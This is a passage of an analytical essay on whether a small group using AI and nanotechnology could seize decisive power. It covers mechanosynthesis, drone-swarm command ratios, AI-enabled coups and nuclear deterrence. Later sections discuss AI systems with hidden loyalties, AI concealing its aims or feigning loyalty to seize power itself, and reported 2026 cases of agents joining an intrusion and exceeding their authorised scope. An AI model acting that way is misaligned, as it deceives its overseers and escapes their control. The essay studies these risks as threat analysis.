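One reader of the sceptical review from 2023 accepted that human scientists might well need its estimated sixty years, but thought a million superintelligent systems could do far more research in a year than the whole field had ever done. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, though only about 5% that it would use diamond-like materials. Elsewhere, another AI optimist imagined 10,000 of the best scientists with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but no useful experiments and limited computing. He gave them perhaps a 40% chance of success, by noticing patterns in existing data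 that everyone else had missed or by looking for a restricted class of structures that are easy to simulate accurately.

His opponent was running a company that was trying to build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, so he did not want to dismiss it as impossible in general. He compared the thought experiment to guessing how many fingers somebody is holding behind their back. A billion years of thought would not help, he argued, because nothing the scientists can see contains the answer.

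That comparison goes too far, since physicists know the laws that govern molecules and could in principle calculate what a given tool will do. But exact calculations take far too long for all but the smallest systems, so chemists use approximations. With density functional theory, the most common of these, the amount of computing grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms need about a thousand times as much. A scientist who can't experiment may have dozens of approximations that all fit the published data and no way to tell which will hold for a new tool. The published data are also unreliable in places, because some experiments don't give the same results when other people repeat them.

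The company founder's narrower complaint was that density functional theory misses the weak attractions between molecules that nanomachines would rely on. This is less serious than he suggested, because chemists routinely add corrections for these forces, and Cowie and colleagues used one.

Their own results show where calculation works and where it fails. When their tool pulls away from the silicon, either of two bonds could break. They calculated a strength of 5.200 electronvolts for the carbon–germanium bond, which holds the carbon to the tool, and 5.139 for the carbon's bond to the silicon surface. These figures alone slightly favour the wrong outcome, with the carbon staying on the tool. In the laboratory, the carbon–germanium bond nearly always broke. A fuller simulation, which followed the atoms as the surfaces separated, agreed with the experiment, though this is weaker evidence if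 the researchers already knew the result.

Theory was a better guide to the redesigned tool. Blue and colleagues expected the change from germanium to carbon to help because it raised the calculated strength of the tool's own bond from 5.213 to 5.488 electronvolts, and it did help. The difference of about 0.3 electronvolts was large enough for a reliable prediction, whereas a difference of 0.06 was too small. This resembles Drexler's argument about designing bridges with wide margins. It also suggests that AI could reduce the number of experiments by searching a huge number of possible tools for those in which the right bond is stronger by much more than the error in the calculation. But a factory would need many reactions, and somebody would have to find a wide margin for each.

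Machine learning has made the calculations much faster. Researchers train a neural network on the results of many quantum calculations, and it then estimates the forces on new arrangements of atoms in a tiny fraction of the time. In *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025), Deng and colleagues tested three widely used networks. All three underestimated the energies and forces at surfaces, around defects and in atoms far from their resting positions, because their training data came mostly from atoms near rest. Mechanosynthesis pulls atoms away from rest at surfaces, often next to a newly made defect, so the sceptics are right that the networks do badly outside their training data, in the conditions mechanosynthesis involves.

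But the error was so regular that training on a single extra example could largely remove it. The example was another quantum calculation, which a computer could produce without a laboratory. This training brings the network closer to the quantum calculations, but correcting errors in the calculations themselves requires measurements of real atoms.

Protein design gives the optimists their best evidence, because laboratories have tested its predictions thousands of times. A common task is to design a protein that sticks to a chosen target. Watson and colleagues, who introduced the design program RFdiffusion in 2023, reported that 19% of the designs they tested worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of their group's earlier method. For BindCraft, which Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, the success rate ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the target and averaged about 46%. A laboratory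 that a few years ago had to make around 500 designs to find one that worked might now need two to five.

These programs owe their success to an unusual stock of data. Biologists have been adding measured protein structures to a shared archive since 1971. DeepMind could draw on about 170,000 of them when it trained AlphaFold, the program that made accurate structure prediction routine. Nothing similar exists for mechanosynthesis, where the three Ottawa results on removing and placing atoms rest on about 740 counted attempts. Sticking to a target also demands less of a protein than working as part of a machine, where it might have to move, survive and not disturb its neighbours.

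Both sides have a point, but about different stages. Once a field has plenty of measurements, AI can replace most of the trial and error. It may need fewer measurements than biologists collected, but someone still has to collect them. If AI does produce a nanofactory quickly, the soft route through proteins seems more likely because it starts where data already exist. Apart from self-copying factories, a head start could matter because a project that has run a million experiments knows things that a rival with equally good AI can't work out by reasoning alone, although a spy could copy the results quickly.

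### Advice and laboratory skill

Until robots do the experiments, an AI system needs people to carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested how well this works with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use AI systems and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet.

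Only about four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

The trial suggests that written tests, on which the same systems did very well, are a poor way to judge how much AI helps in the laboratory. Like Aum Shinrikyo's failures in biology, it also suggests that good instructions can't replace practical skill.

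The trial is much weaker evidence about a small group with a nanofactory. So few people finished that the researchers could easily have missed a real benefit on the main outcome. The AI systems dated from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best ones. Novices may also fail to ask the right questions or recognise a bad answer, whereas a group with a sixty-day lead would employ trained people. Trained people might gain more from AI because they could use its advice, or less because they already knew most of it. The trial also used tasks with known solutions, whereas the Ottawa chemists had to work out how to place carbon on silicon, which nobody had done before.

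### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory would replace skilled hands with robots that carry out experiments chosen by an AI system. Robots can work all night and repeat a movement exactly, and they record their failures, which people often leave out of published papers. If the results of each round of testing feed into the next within minutes, the diagnosis term in the testing formula falls almost to zero and the other terms shrink a little, though cooling a microscope to near absolute zero still takes as long as before.

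An early example was the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where robots mixed and heated powders to make inorganic materials. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. In 2024, Leeman and colleagues re-examined the measurements and argued that none of the materials was new. They argued that the software had often misread the data, in many cases mistaking a known material for a new, ordered version of it. The disagreement was over what the robots had made, rather than whether they could do the physical work. The AI research agents that handled the engineering well but the judgement badly had a similar weakness.

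People also disagree about how long it would take to build a laboratory good enough for nanotechnology. The 2023 review argued that an AI system trying to develop it would either have to rely on people to do the experiments, which would limit it to human speed, or wait for people to build it a specialised automated laboratory, probably over several years. The reader who had put the odds of a nanofactory at 50% replied that people could do the physical work for the AI, and that an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or at most about two. But he was assuming a million superintelligent systems with an obedient nation to serve them. A group of fifty would not have a nation to serve it, so the slower estimate seems closer to the truth for such a group, even if its AI is excellent.

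At today's stage, a small group more or less does own the laboratory. The Ottawa company's predecessor was already at work in 2008, according to a biography of one of its scientists in the announcement *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints currency and passports, bought it in 2017. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) describes a C$40 million government contribution to a C$220 million project to bring atomically precise manufacturing to market, which was expected to create 469 jobs at the two firms. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, gives a five-year schedule. Seven years later the company had its eighteen carbon atoms. The paper describing them has 47 authors, almost the size of the hypothetical group, although they also thank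 a separate hardware team.

A few dozen specialists backed by patient, wealthy owners can therefore do leading research in this field. Moving from research to a factory would presumably take many more instruments and people, and a decade or two of steady funding. That rules out almost every group without a company or government already behind it.

Hiding such a laboratory might be easier than paying for it. The experts in the 2015 review thought a sudden jump in dangerous capability was extremely unlikely to surprise a close observer of the field unless the work took place in a secret "Manhattan Project", and they disagreed about how plausible that was. The 2022 forecaster expected many years of obvious activity, and thought people would notice even a secret project when the relevant academics stopped publishing. These expectations are reasonable for a large programme, but they depend on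 somebody watching, and few people have been. A building full of cold microscopes also looks much like any other semiconductor laboratory, and most people would not have expected a banknote printer to lead in mechanosynthesis. The owners would mainly have to hide the purpose of the work, which most of the staff wouldn't need to know.

Weapons are harder to hide once testing moves outdoors. A group can check a motor or a sensor in a basement, but to learn whether a thousand aircraft can find their targets together in bad weather, it has to fly them outside. Satellites and neighbours can see the flights, and a failed test may leave wreckage for others to study. A faction inside a military could book a test range and call the flights a routine trial. Anyone else would have to either test where people might see or attack with weapons that had never flown.

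## Commanding the weapons: loyal AI in place of soldiers and staff

Suppose the group finishes design and testing, and its factories build a million machines. Fifty people now have to decide where each machine goes, what it attacks and when it stops. They also have to know what their opponents are doing, keep the machines powered and repaired, and govern if they win. In a large army, hundreds of thousands of people share this work.

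### How many machines one person can direct

An operator can leave a machine alone for a while and then has to attend to it. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a paper on commanding several drones in ordinary language, draws on earlier research to explain the limit. The number of robots one person can handle depends on how long each can go unattended compared with how long it takes to service. If a machine runs alone for n seconds and then needs s seconds of attention,

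machines per operator = (n + s) ÷ s

If a drone can run alone for fifty seconds and then needs ten seconds of an operator's attention, one operator can handle six drones. Fifty people with a million machines would have 20,000 each. At ten seconds per machine, each machine would have to run alone for about 2.3 days between checks, even if the operators never slept. If they worked in three shifts, that interval would grow to almost a week.

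Drones in service today need far more people than that. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from The Economist, even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, unless it flies a preset path. Ukrainian units have begun to use small swarms run by software from the company Swarmer, typically with one scout and two bombers. The Straits Times reports a single operator for the three drones. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reports a crew of three (an operator, a planner and a navigator), which is still one person per drone.

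In these swarms, the operator chooses the targets and authorises force, and the drones coordinate which of them acts and when. In January 2026, the American company Auterion reported a similar arrangement, in which one operator directed three drones at three targets on a Florida range. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* is based on the company's press release.

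Chinese claims are much higher. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) relays a state television report that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, and Asia Society (2026) traces the claim to a test by China's National University of Defense Technology. A state-owned firm says that one person can control 96, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* cautions that nobody has independently verified what the 96-drone system can do. The system also includes launch vehicles, a command vehicle and a support vehicle, so the one-person figure presumably excludes the crews who operate them.

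Some years ago DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme that tested large swarms of vehicles for use in cities. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes one team's system, which was designed to let a single operator command up to 250 vehicles, though the team's final fleet had only 183. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team that set out to test whether one operator could command more than 150.

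The table shows how many people a million machines would need at each of these ratios. The rows for Swarmer's largest test and its design limit assume a single operator.

| Case | Machines per person | People for a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone with the largest crew | 1/6 | 6,000,000 |
| Swarmer in combat, whole crew | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Swarmer in combat, operator only | 3 | about 333,000 |
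| Swarmer's largest successful test | 25 | 40,000 |
| Chinese state firm's claim | 96 | about 10,400 |
| Chinese military university's claim | 200 | 5,000 |
| Swarmer's design limit | 690 | about 1,450 |
| The group of fifty | 20,000 | 50 |

The combat figures deserve the most weight because they reflect what crews will rely on when an enemy is interfering. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist that mature swarms of even tens of drones were two or three years away, largely because the radio networks linking them are hard to enlarge. The Pentagon is still paying for the basic software. In January 2026 it opened a competition, with awards of up to $100 million, for a program that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet. The department announced progress on 19 November, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).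 But it will publish results only after the competition ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*.

Machines can reduce the work without being fully autonomous. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that a focus on fully autonomous swarms misses gains available now, such as having one operator control drones that respond to some threats automatically. That could plausibly raise the number of drones per operator from three to dozens. Such improvements won't be enough for the group of fifty, which needs a ratio a hundred times higher than the highest Chinese claim.

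### A staff made of software

Armies solve the ratio problem with layers of command. If every commander directs ten subordinates, a million machines need 100,000 commanders at the bottom, 10,000 above them, and so on up to one, for a total of 111,111. Fifty people can fill the top two layers and part of the third, so AI would have to fill the other 99.95% of posts.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* describes a small system in which one person commands several drones through AI agents. The operator types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire. One agent plans the search, and a separate agent for each drone checks what that drone's camera has found. The researchers tried it with one to five drones. Because the agents monitor each drone in place of a human, more computing power could in principle let one operator command more drones.

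The computing might be affordable. If each AI commander cost a dollar an hour to run, which is purely an assumption, 111,000 of them would cost about $160 million over a sixty-day lead. A company could easily pay that, but a group of outsiders would struggle to. The group would also depend on a data centre that somebody else could switch off. It could avoid this by putting the AI inside the machines, but those copies would be harder to correct or recall.

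The same applies to intelligence work. If each machine sends one report an hour, the group receives 24 million reports a day. A person who reads one every ten seconds for twelve hours gets through 4,320, so fifty people could read less than 1% of the reports. AI would have to choose which ones were important enough to show them, and almost everything the group knew about the war would depend on those choices.

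Governing may take more staff than fighting. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual put the usual recommendation for controlling a contested area at twenty to twenty-five soldiers or police per thousand residents. At the lower figure, controlling a country of fifty million people would take a million soldiers or police. The rule is crude, and cheap surveillance might reduce the number a lot, but a million is 20,000 times the size of the group.

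A conquered population can also stop cooperating. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of a military coup in Ghana, after which discontent spread so widely that power eventually returned to a more democratic government. He thought sufficiently powerful AI would change this, because a new regime could replace the people who refused to work for it. To do this, a small group would have to automate much of an economy as well as an army.

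### Why skill is not enough

The AI in all of these posts must be both capable of the job and loyal to the group. A loyal AI here means one that reliably carries out the wishes of one person or group, even against the interests of others. An AI can be skilled without being loyal, or loyal without being skilled. For example, a brilliant AI commander might refuse to attack civilians, or might report the plot to its developer, while an obedient but mediocre one would follow the group's orders but could lose the battle.

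Human soldiers have the same two qualities, and plotters have often found loyalty harder to get. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally controlled the army and the security services, and they sent tanks into Moscow. But officers, including those of an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

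Loyalty matters more as machines become more independent. Swarmer designed its software for operators who may be able to transmit only once a minute because of enemy interference. The Chinese firm's engineers say that their drones can finish a mission with no signal at all. Machines that need no instructions are harder to jam, but they act on whatever judgement their makers gave them, and the group using them may be unable to switch them off.

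Amodei has raised a related worry about accountability. As DroneXL (2026) paraphrases him, many operators now manage a few weapons, but AI could let one operator manage thousands, leaving nobody else in a position to object.

### The case that AI could replace the people who refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest treatment of this possibility in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse. They count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but few in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers would remove the need to persuade anyone.

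They discuss AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber operations, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They say that today's systems fall far short of this. They identify three things that would make a coup more likely once such AI exists.

One possibility is an AI workforce openly loyal to an institution's leaders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect this by default, because many people would press for AI that obeys the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and could argue that military AI should simply follow his orders. In one of their scenarios, a government rushes robots into service during a crisis. The designers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never decide which takes priority.

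They also worry about hidden loyalties, where an AI system, like a human spy, appears to serve an institution but serves somebody else. They consider senior people at a leading AI company the most likely source, because such people could have one generation of AI pass the loyalty on to the next. Researchers have shown that an AI system can conceal its aims in simple cases, but in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover, and producing it took a lot of technical work. Nobody knows whether concealment or detection will improve faster.

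The last danger is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Opponents with equally good AI could use it to block a coup, but they may not have it. The leading systems may become so expensive that very few organisations can build them, and those organisations may restrict the most dangerous abilities to a few senior people. Forethought's researchers estimate that by 2030 one company might run between one billion and ten billion copies of an AI worker, on the generous assumption that AI uses computing as efficiently as the human brain. The 111,000 AI commanders would then use at most about one ten-thousandth of the company's computing, which a few insiders might well be able to hide.

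These dangers reinforce each other. A head of state with exclusive access to the best AI could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and a company leader could use it to keep outside inspectors from finding hidden loyalties.

The researchers describe three ways to turn such AI into military power. Somebody might give orders through a badly designed chain of command, use a loyalty hidden in the AI, or take over military AI systems by hacking them. The last route is appealing because a cyberattack can give the attacker control of a country's forces, not just disable them, according to footnotes in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). All three routes require a military that has already automated a good part of its forces, but the plotters don't have to design or build anything.

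On AXRP, Davidson thought that such a coup might need only 10% of an automated army if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He drew on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains military coups as a problem of expectations. No soldier wants to be in a bloodbath or on the losing side, so each tries to guess whom the others will support. A minority that seems certain to win can therefore prevail over a majority that dislikes it.

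That argument works only inside one country, where soldiers may be unsure which of two leaders to obey. A foreign army under attack has no such doubt. A faction could perhaps use a tenth of a state's machines to take it over, but it would still have to fight every other state in the ordinary way. Forethought's researchers suggest that a coup in the leading AI country could eventually give the coup's leaders control of the world, but this depends on that country already being far ahead of its rivals, including the nuclear-armed ones.

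### Building a private force

In the remaining route, which is the closest to the question about nanofactories, a company or a group of officials uses its AI to develop new weapons, builds them in automated factories and overthrows the government before anyone can react. Today nobody can raise an army in secret because it takes many people and a long time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove both obstacles. They expect that one project's AI will be able to put more thought into military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

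Thought is only part of the work, however, because the plotters also have to test and build the weapons. In one scenario from the paper, a company raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive has the factories make an army of small drones. The factories are public knowledge and only their sudden switch to making drones is a surprise, so the government's best chance to act comes while the company is still growing.

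Davidson was more cautious about this route in the interview. He thought it unclear whether exclusive access to AI could produce a coup without loyal AI in the armed forces. He said a quick private build-up, which might involve weapons such as nanobots, relied on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. He thought the plotters' most obvious use of superior AI would be to get loyal systems into existing forces.

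That seems right, and it counts against the original picture of a small group with a nanofactory. A group that takes over an automated army has to solve only command and can begin years earlier, whereas one that builds a private army also has to solve design, production and testing, all within the lead. If AI makes a small group powerful, it will probably do so first through weapons that a state has paid for.

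### Who could hold such an AI

Outsiders have the weakest position. They would have to steal a leading system or train their own. Forethought's paper cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI internally before release, notes that intruders might steal a system. They would still need somewhere to run it. They would also have no place in any chain of command, so even a perfectly loyal AI would give them control of only the machines they could build or break into.

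Company leaders already have the system and the computing power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a hypothetical executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to a new system and begin to use it for themselves because nobody is checking. Daniel Filan asked Davidson in an interview why arms manufacturers don't stage coups, since they have plenty of weapons. Davidson answered that they need soldiers to use the weapons, and those soldiers are loyal to the law. A country also buys from several manufacturers, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and one or two dominant AI companies could replace the many suppliers.

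But company leaders would have to keep the loyalty hidden, possibly for years. Davidson pointed out that someone might test a stored copy of the system five years later with a method that did not exist when the company trained it. He also doubted that one general-purpose AI would control every weapon directly. An automated military would probably run hundreds of specialised AI systems on different equipment, and contractors and security staff would check the designs. Making all of those systems secretly loyal to one person might be too difficult even for very capable AI.

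Officials have less access to the technology but far more authority. A head of state can openly demand loyal military AI and say that the constitution requires it, so the plan does not depend on secrecy. But opponents would also see what was happening and could go to court, resign or protest. Davidson thought leaders who already ruled with few checks, as in China and Russia, were best placed because they had completed much of the process without AI.

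The number of people in a plot matters mainly because any of them might reveal it. If each member has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot, the chance of exposure is about 5% with five members and 40% with fifty, and a plot of a thousand is almost certain to be exposed. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a plotter would want AI to replace most of the conspirators. The AI would leave other traces, such as records of computing use and of what people asked it to do. A company leader might be able to restrict those records, but doing so could make colleagues suspicious.

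An official with open authority over automated forces seems the most dangerous, followed by a company leader. A group of fifty outsiders seems much less dangerous than either. A nanofactory could narrow the gap by letting the group build both machines and computers, but its members would still lack the legal authority that makes other people hesitate to resist.

### Would the AI obey?

An AI system that can seize power for somebody might seize it for itself. Filan put this to Davidson as a reason for hope. If a company can give an AI system hidden aims, its leaders ought to wonder whether the system has other hidden aims that they don't know about. Even if they are 95% confident that it doesn't, a 5% chance of handing the world to the system is a bad risk for the head of an AI company, who already has a comfortable life.

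Davidson was not persuaded. He thought a company could have strong evidence about its own system from tests that outsiders can't run. A huge research effort could also teach an AI system to hide something more easily than the system could work out by itself how to deceive its makers, so hidden loyalties would probably become possible before that kind of deception. And a company that had already decided to release a system despite some risk might not see much extra risk in making it loyal to one person. He did accept part of Filan's argument. A plotter would need to push the AI into the armed forces faster and more widely than rival companies pushed theirs, and anyone who feared losing control would hesitate to do that.

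The reply is stronger as a warning to the public than as encouragement to a plotter. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup using an AI system that only pretended to be loyal might well succeed until the system took power from the person it had helped. The government would still have fallen, but the small group would have gained nothing lasting. This risk can deter plotters only if they recognize it.

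Developers can also train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, as Davidson and his co-authors want. This would probably stop many outsiders, who mostly have access only to products with the safeguards in place. It offers less protection against insiders, who include the people deciding what the AI should refuse. In 2025 some employees of AI companies could already use versions with few safeguards, and a chief executive might demand one on the pretext that it would be more convenient for everyone. Some steps towards a coup also look like ordinary lobbying or security work, so even a law-abiding system might unknowingly help with them.

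Filan asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop a coup. Davidson's answer depends on the kind of plot. If the plotters have exclusive access to the best AI, their opponents' AI is worse. If the plot relies on an openly loyal robot army, opponents may have equally good AI, but they can't install it in robots that the government owns, so it can advise them but not control the robots.

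This answer is convincing for an official who already controls the robots. It is less convincing for a company or a group of outsiders, who would need a wide and lasting lead in capability. By the time the paper appeared, three companies had each held the top score at some point on a difficult science test that the paper uses as a guide to the frontier. If several companies remain within a few months of each other, at least one of them can probably supply a threatened government with AI almost as good as the plotter's. The argument about exclusive access therefore depends heavily on one project pulling away from the rest, or on a government merging the projects.

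Two events in 2026 provide some direct evidence on whether AI systems obey. In July, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security evaluation took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's August report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

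Neither case involved an attempt to take over a country, and neither system had been through training meant to make it loyal to one person. A plotter might like an AI system that ignores other people's rules, but would still need it to respect the plotter's own limits, such as "do nothing that anyone will notice until next month". A single unauthorised action while the plan is still secret could reveal the project and end the lead.

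The number of agents at Hugging Face is also a concern for anyone who plans to command through copies of an AI system. Every copy has the same faults, and copies can influence each other, so hundreds may disobey together. Soldiers also mutiny, but they differ in temperament and background far more than copies of one program do.

OpenAI was also able to wait, because it could shelve a product and keep its business. A group in the middle of a sixty-day lead would lose almost a quarter of that lead if it stopped for two weeks to investigate its AI, so it would be under great pressure to keep using a system it had reason to distrust.

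The group could test beforehand whether its AI would obey. Three hundred trials without a failure are good evidence of a failure rate below 1%. By the same rule, the group would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the AI would disobey fewer than one important order in 10,000. A simulator could run that many, but the result would apply to a real coup only if the AI behaved the same way when it could tell that the orders, and the people it was acting against, were real.

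## Whether the lead would be decisive against nuclear-armed states

Even if the AI obeyed, the machines worked and the group still had a few weeks before anyone else caught up, a better factory alone would not stop the nine nuclear-armed states from firing their weapons. To achieve Bostrom's "complete world domination", the group would have to impose its will on all nine.

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes the threat of such retaliation as a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never entered total war. To dominate a state with this capability, a group would have to eliminate almost all of it almost at once, or convince the state's leaders that the group could do so.

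### What a disarming attack would have to achieve

In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to remove a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fired. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds that the attack would have to succeed before the rival could launch on warning, or fire as soon as its sensors report an attack.

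Missile defence gives the simplest example of how demanding this is. If a defence stops each of n warheads independently with probability p, then

chance that none gets through = pⁿ

If a defence has an independent 99% chance of stopping each of 100 warheads, its chance of stopping all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one would probably get through.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | None of 10 gets through | None of 100 gets through | None of 1,000 gets through |
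|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

North Korea probably has about 50 warheads, Britain a little over 200, China at least 600 and Russia several thousand. Even against 50 warheads, a defence with a 99% chance of stopping each one would have about a 40% chance of letting at least one through.

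An attacker could combine a surprise strike with missile defences. If the strike destroyed 95% of 100 warheads and the defences stopped 95% of the rest, each warhead would have a 0.25% chance of getting through. The attacker would have about a 78% chance of stopping all 100, compared with less than 1% using either method alone. There would still be more than a one-in-five chance of a nuclear explosion on the attacker's territory.

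Real failures would not be independent, because many warheads travel together. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200. If a state has four submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, there is a 19% chance that at least one survives with all its warheads.

Faults can also affect a whole defence at once. Suppose a defence works perfectly 99% of the time, but a software error makes every interceptor miss the other 1%. It still stops 99% of warheads on average, but its chance of stopping all 100 is now 99%, instead of the 37% it would be if interceptors failed independently. The other 1% of the time, all 100 arrive. Linked failures can therefore make complete success more likely and failure far worse, and the attacker could not tell from tests of single interceptors which kind of defence it had.

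Confirming that a defence is 99.99% effective would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, the same number as the test of the AI's obedience. Engineers could run these trials against their own missiles, but not against the rival's real decoys and tactics. They also could not rehearse the whole attack, because the rival's forces would have to take part. Because a disarming strike has to work the first time, the group could not learn from its mistakes as it could in an ordinary war, where it could lose some machines and keep fighting.

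### The case that AI could undo deterrence

Aschenbrenner made an early and very confident version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could respond. In his account, better sensors and analysis would find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, large numbers of small autonomous machines would sabotage nuclear forces from within, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.

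Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence was the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition did not clearly outnumber Iraq's army, but its technology was twenty to thirty years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage, and that even a few months might be enough if AI improved very rapidly.

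In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud had already objected to using this war as a guide. He argued that Iraq had old technology, few resources of its own and no allies to call on, so its defeat did not show how the same weapons would perform against a roughly equal opponent. The war is good evidence that a moderate lead in technology can destroy an army, but because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, it provides almost no evidence about nuclear retaliation.

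Aschenbrenner also pointed out that Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of some 300 missiles that Iran launched in one attack. That was an impressive defence against conventional warheads. At the same rate, about three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would not. The paper places next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure at the lower level. A monopoly might come from the ability to find submarines anywhere in the ocean, locate every mobile launcher, or stop any retaliatory strike with missile defences.

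Most of the weapons that a small group could plausibly design belong at the lower level. They could make the group very dangerous to countries without nuclear weapons, or give it leverage in disputes that a nuclear power did not consider vital, but they would not meet Bostrom's definition. Hendrycks and his co-authors list the stronger possibilities but don't estimate how likely each one is.

Pimpale makes a more specific argument based on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence always loses. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival had no comparable AI, the defender could easily build more interceptors than the rival could build missiles. He thinks AI could cut the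 cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

Cutting the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile. A much richer defender could still win at that cost, though it would probably need several interceptors for each missile, and more for decoys.

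Pimpale's evidence on costs also doesn't fully support a tenfold reduction. He examined the accounts of two space-launch companies, where research and development took 28–48% of spending, administration and sales took 21–22%, and the direct cost of what they sold took the remaining 31–51%. If AI made everything except the direct costs free, total spending would fall by about half to two-thirds. To reach a tenfold reduction, direct costs, which include materials, welding and assembly, would have to fall by 68–80%. Some of this work is also done at a desk, as Pimpale points out, but probably not enough to allow a reduction that large. A nanofactory could reduce the other direct costs, so his argument is stronger if the group has both technologies.

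Leaders have hesitated to attack nuclear forces partly because the fallout would kill tens of millions of people. Pimpale points out that more accurate missiles would let an attacker use much smaller warheads, and he cites an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths. That would remove one reason for hesitation, but it would not make the attacker more likely to find every submarine.

A small group also could not hide the largest projects in these arguments. Putting tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit would take many launches that everyone could see. Winter-Levy thinks an improvement in analysis would be easier to hide. A state that already collects satellite images and intercepted signals might suddenly use AI to extract much more information from them, and its rivals might not notice. A faction inside an intelligence agency could benefit from this, but a company or a group of outsiders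 would first have to obtain the data.

### Why a first strike would remain a gamble

A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argues that the winner of an AI race will not rule the world if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if AI threatens deterrence, it endangers everybody, whoever wins.

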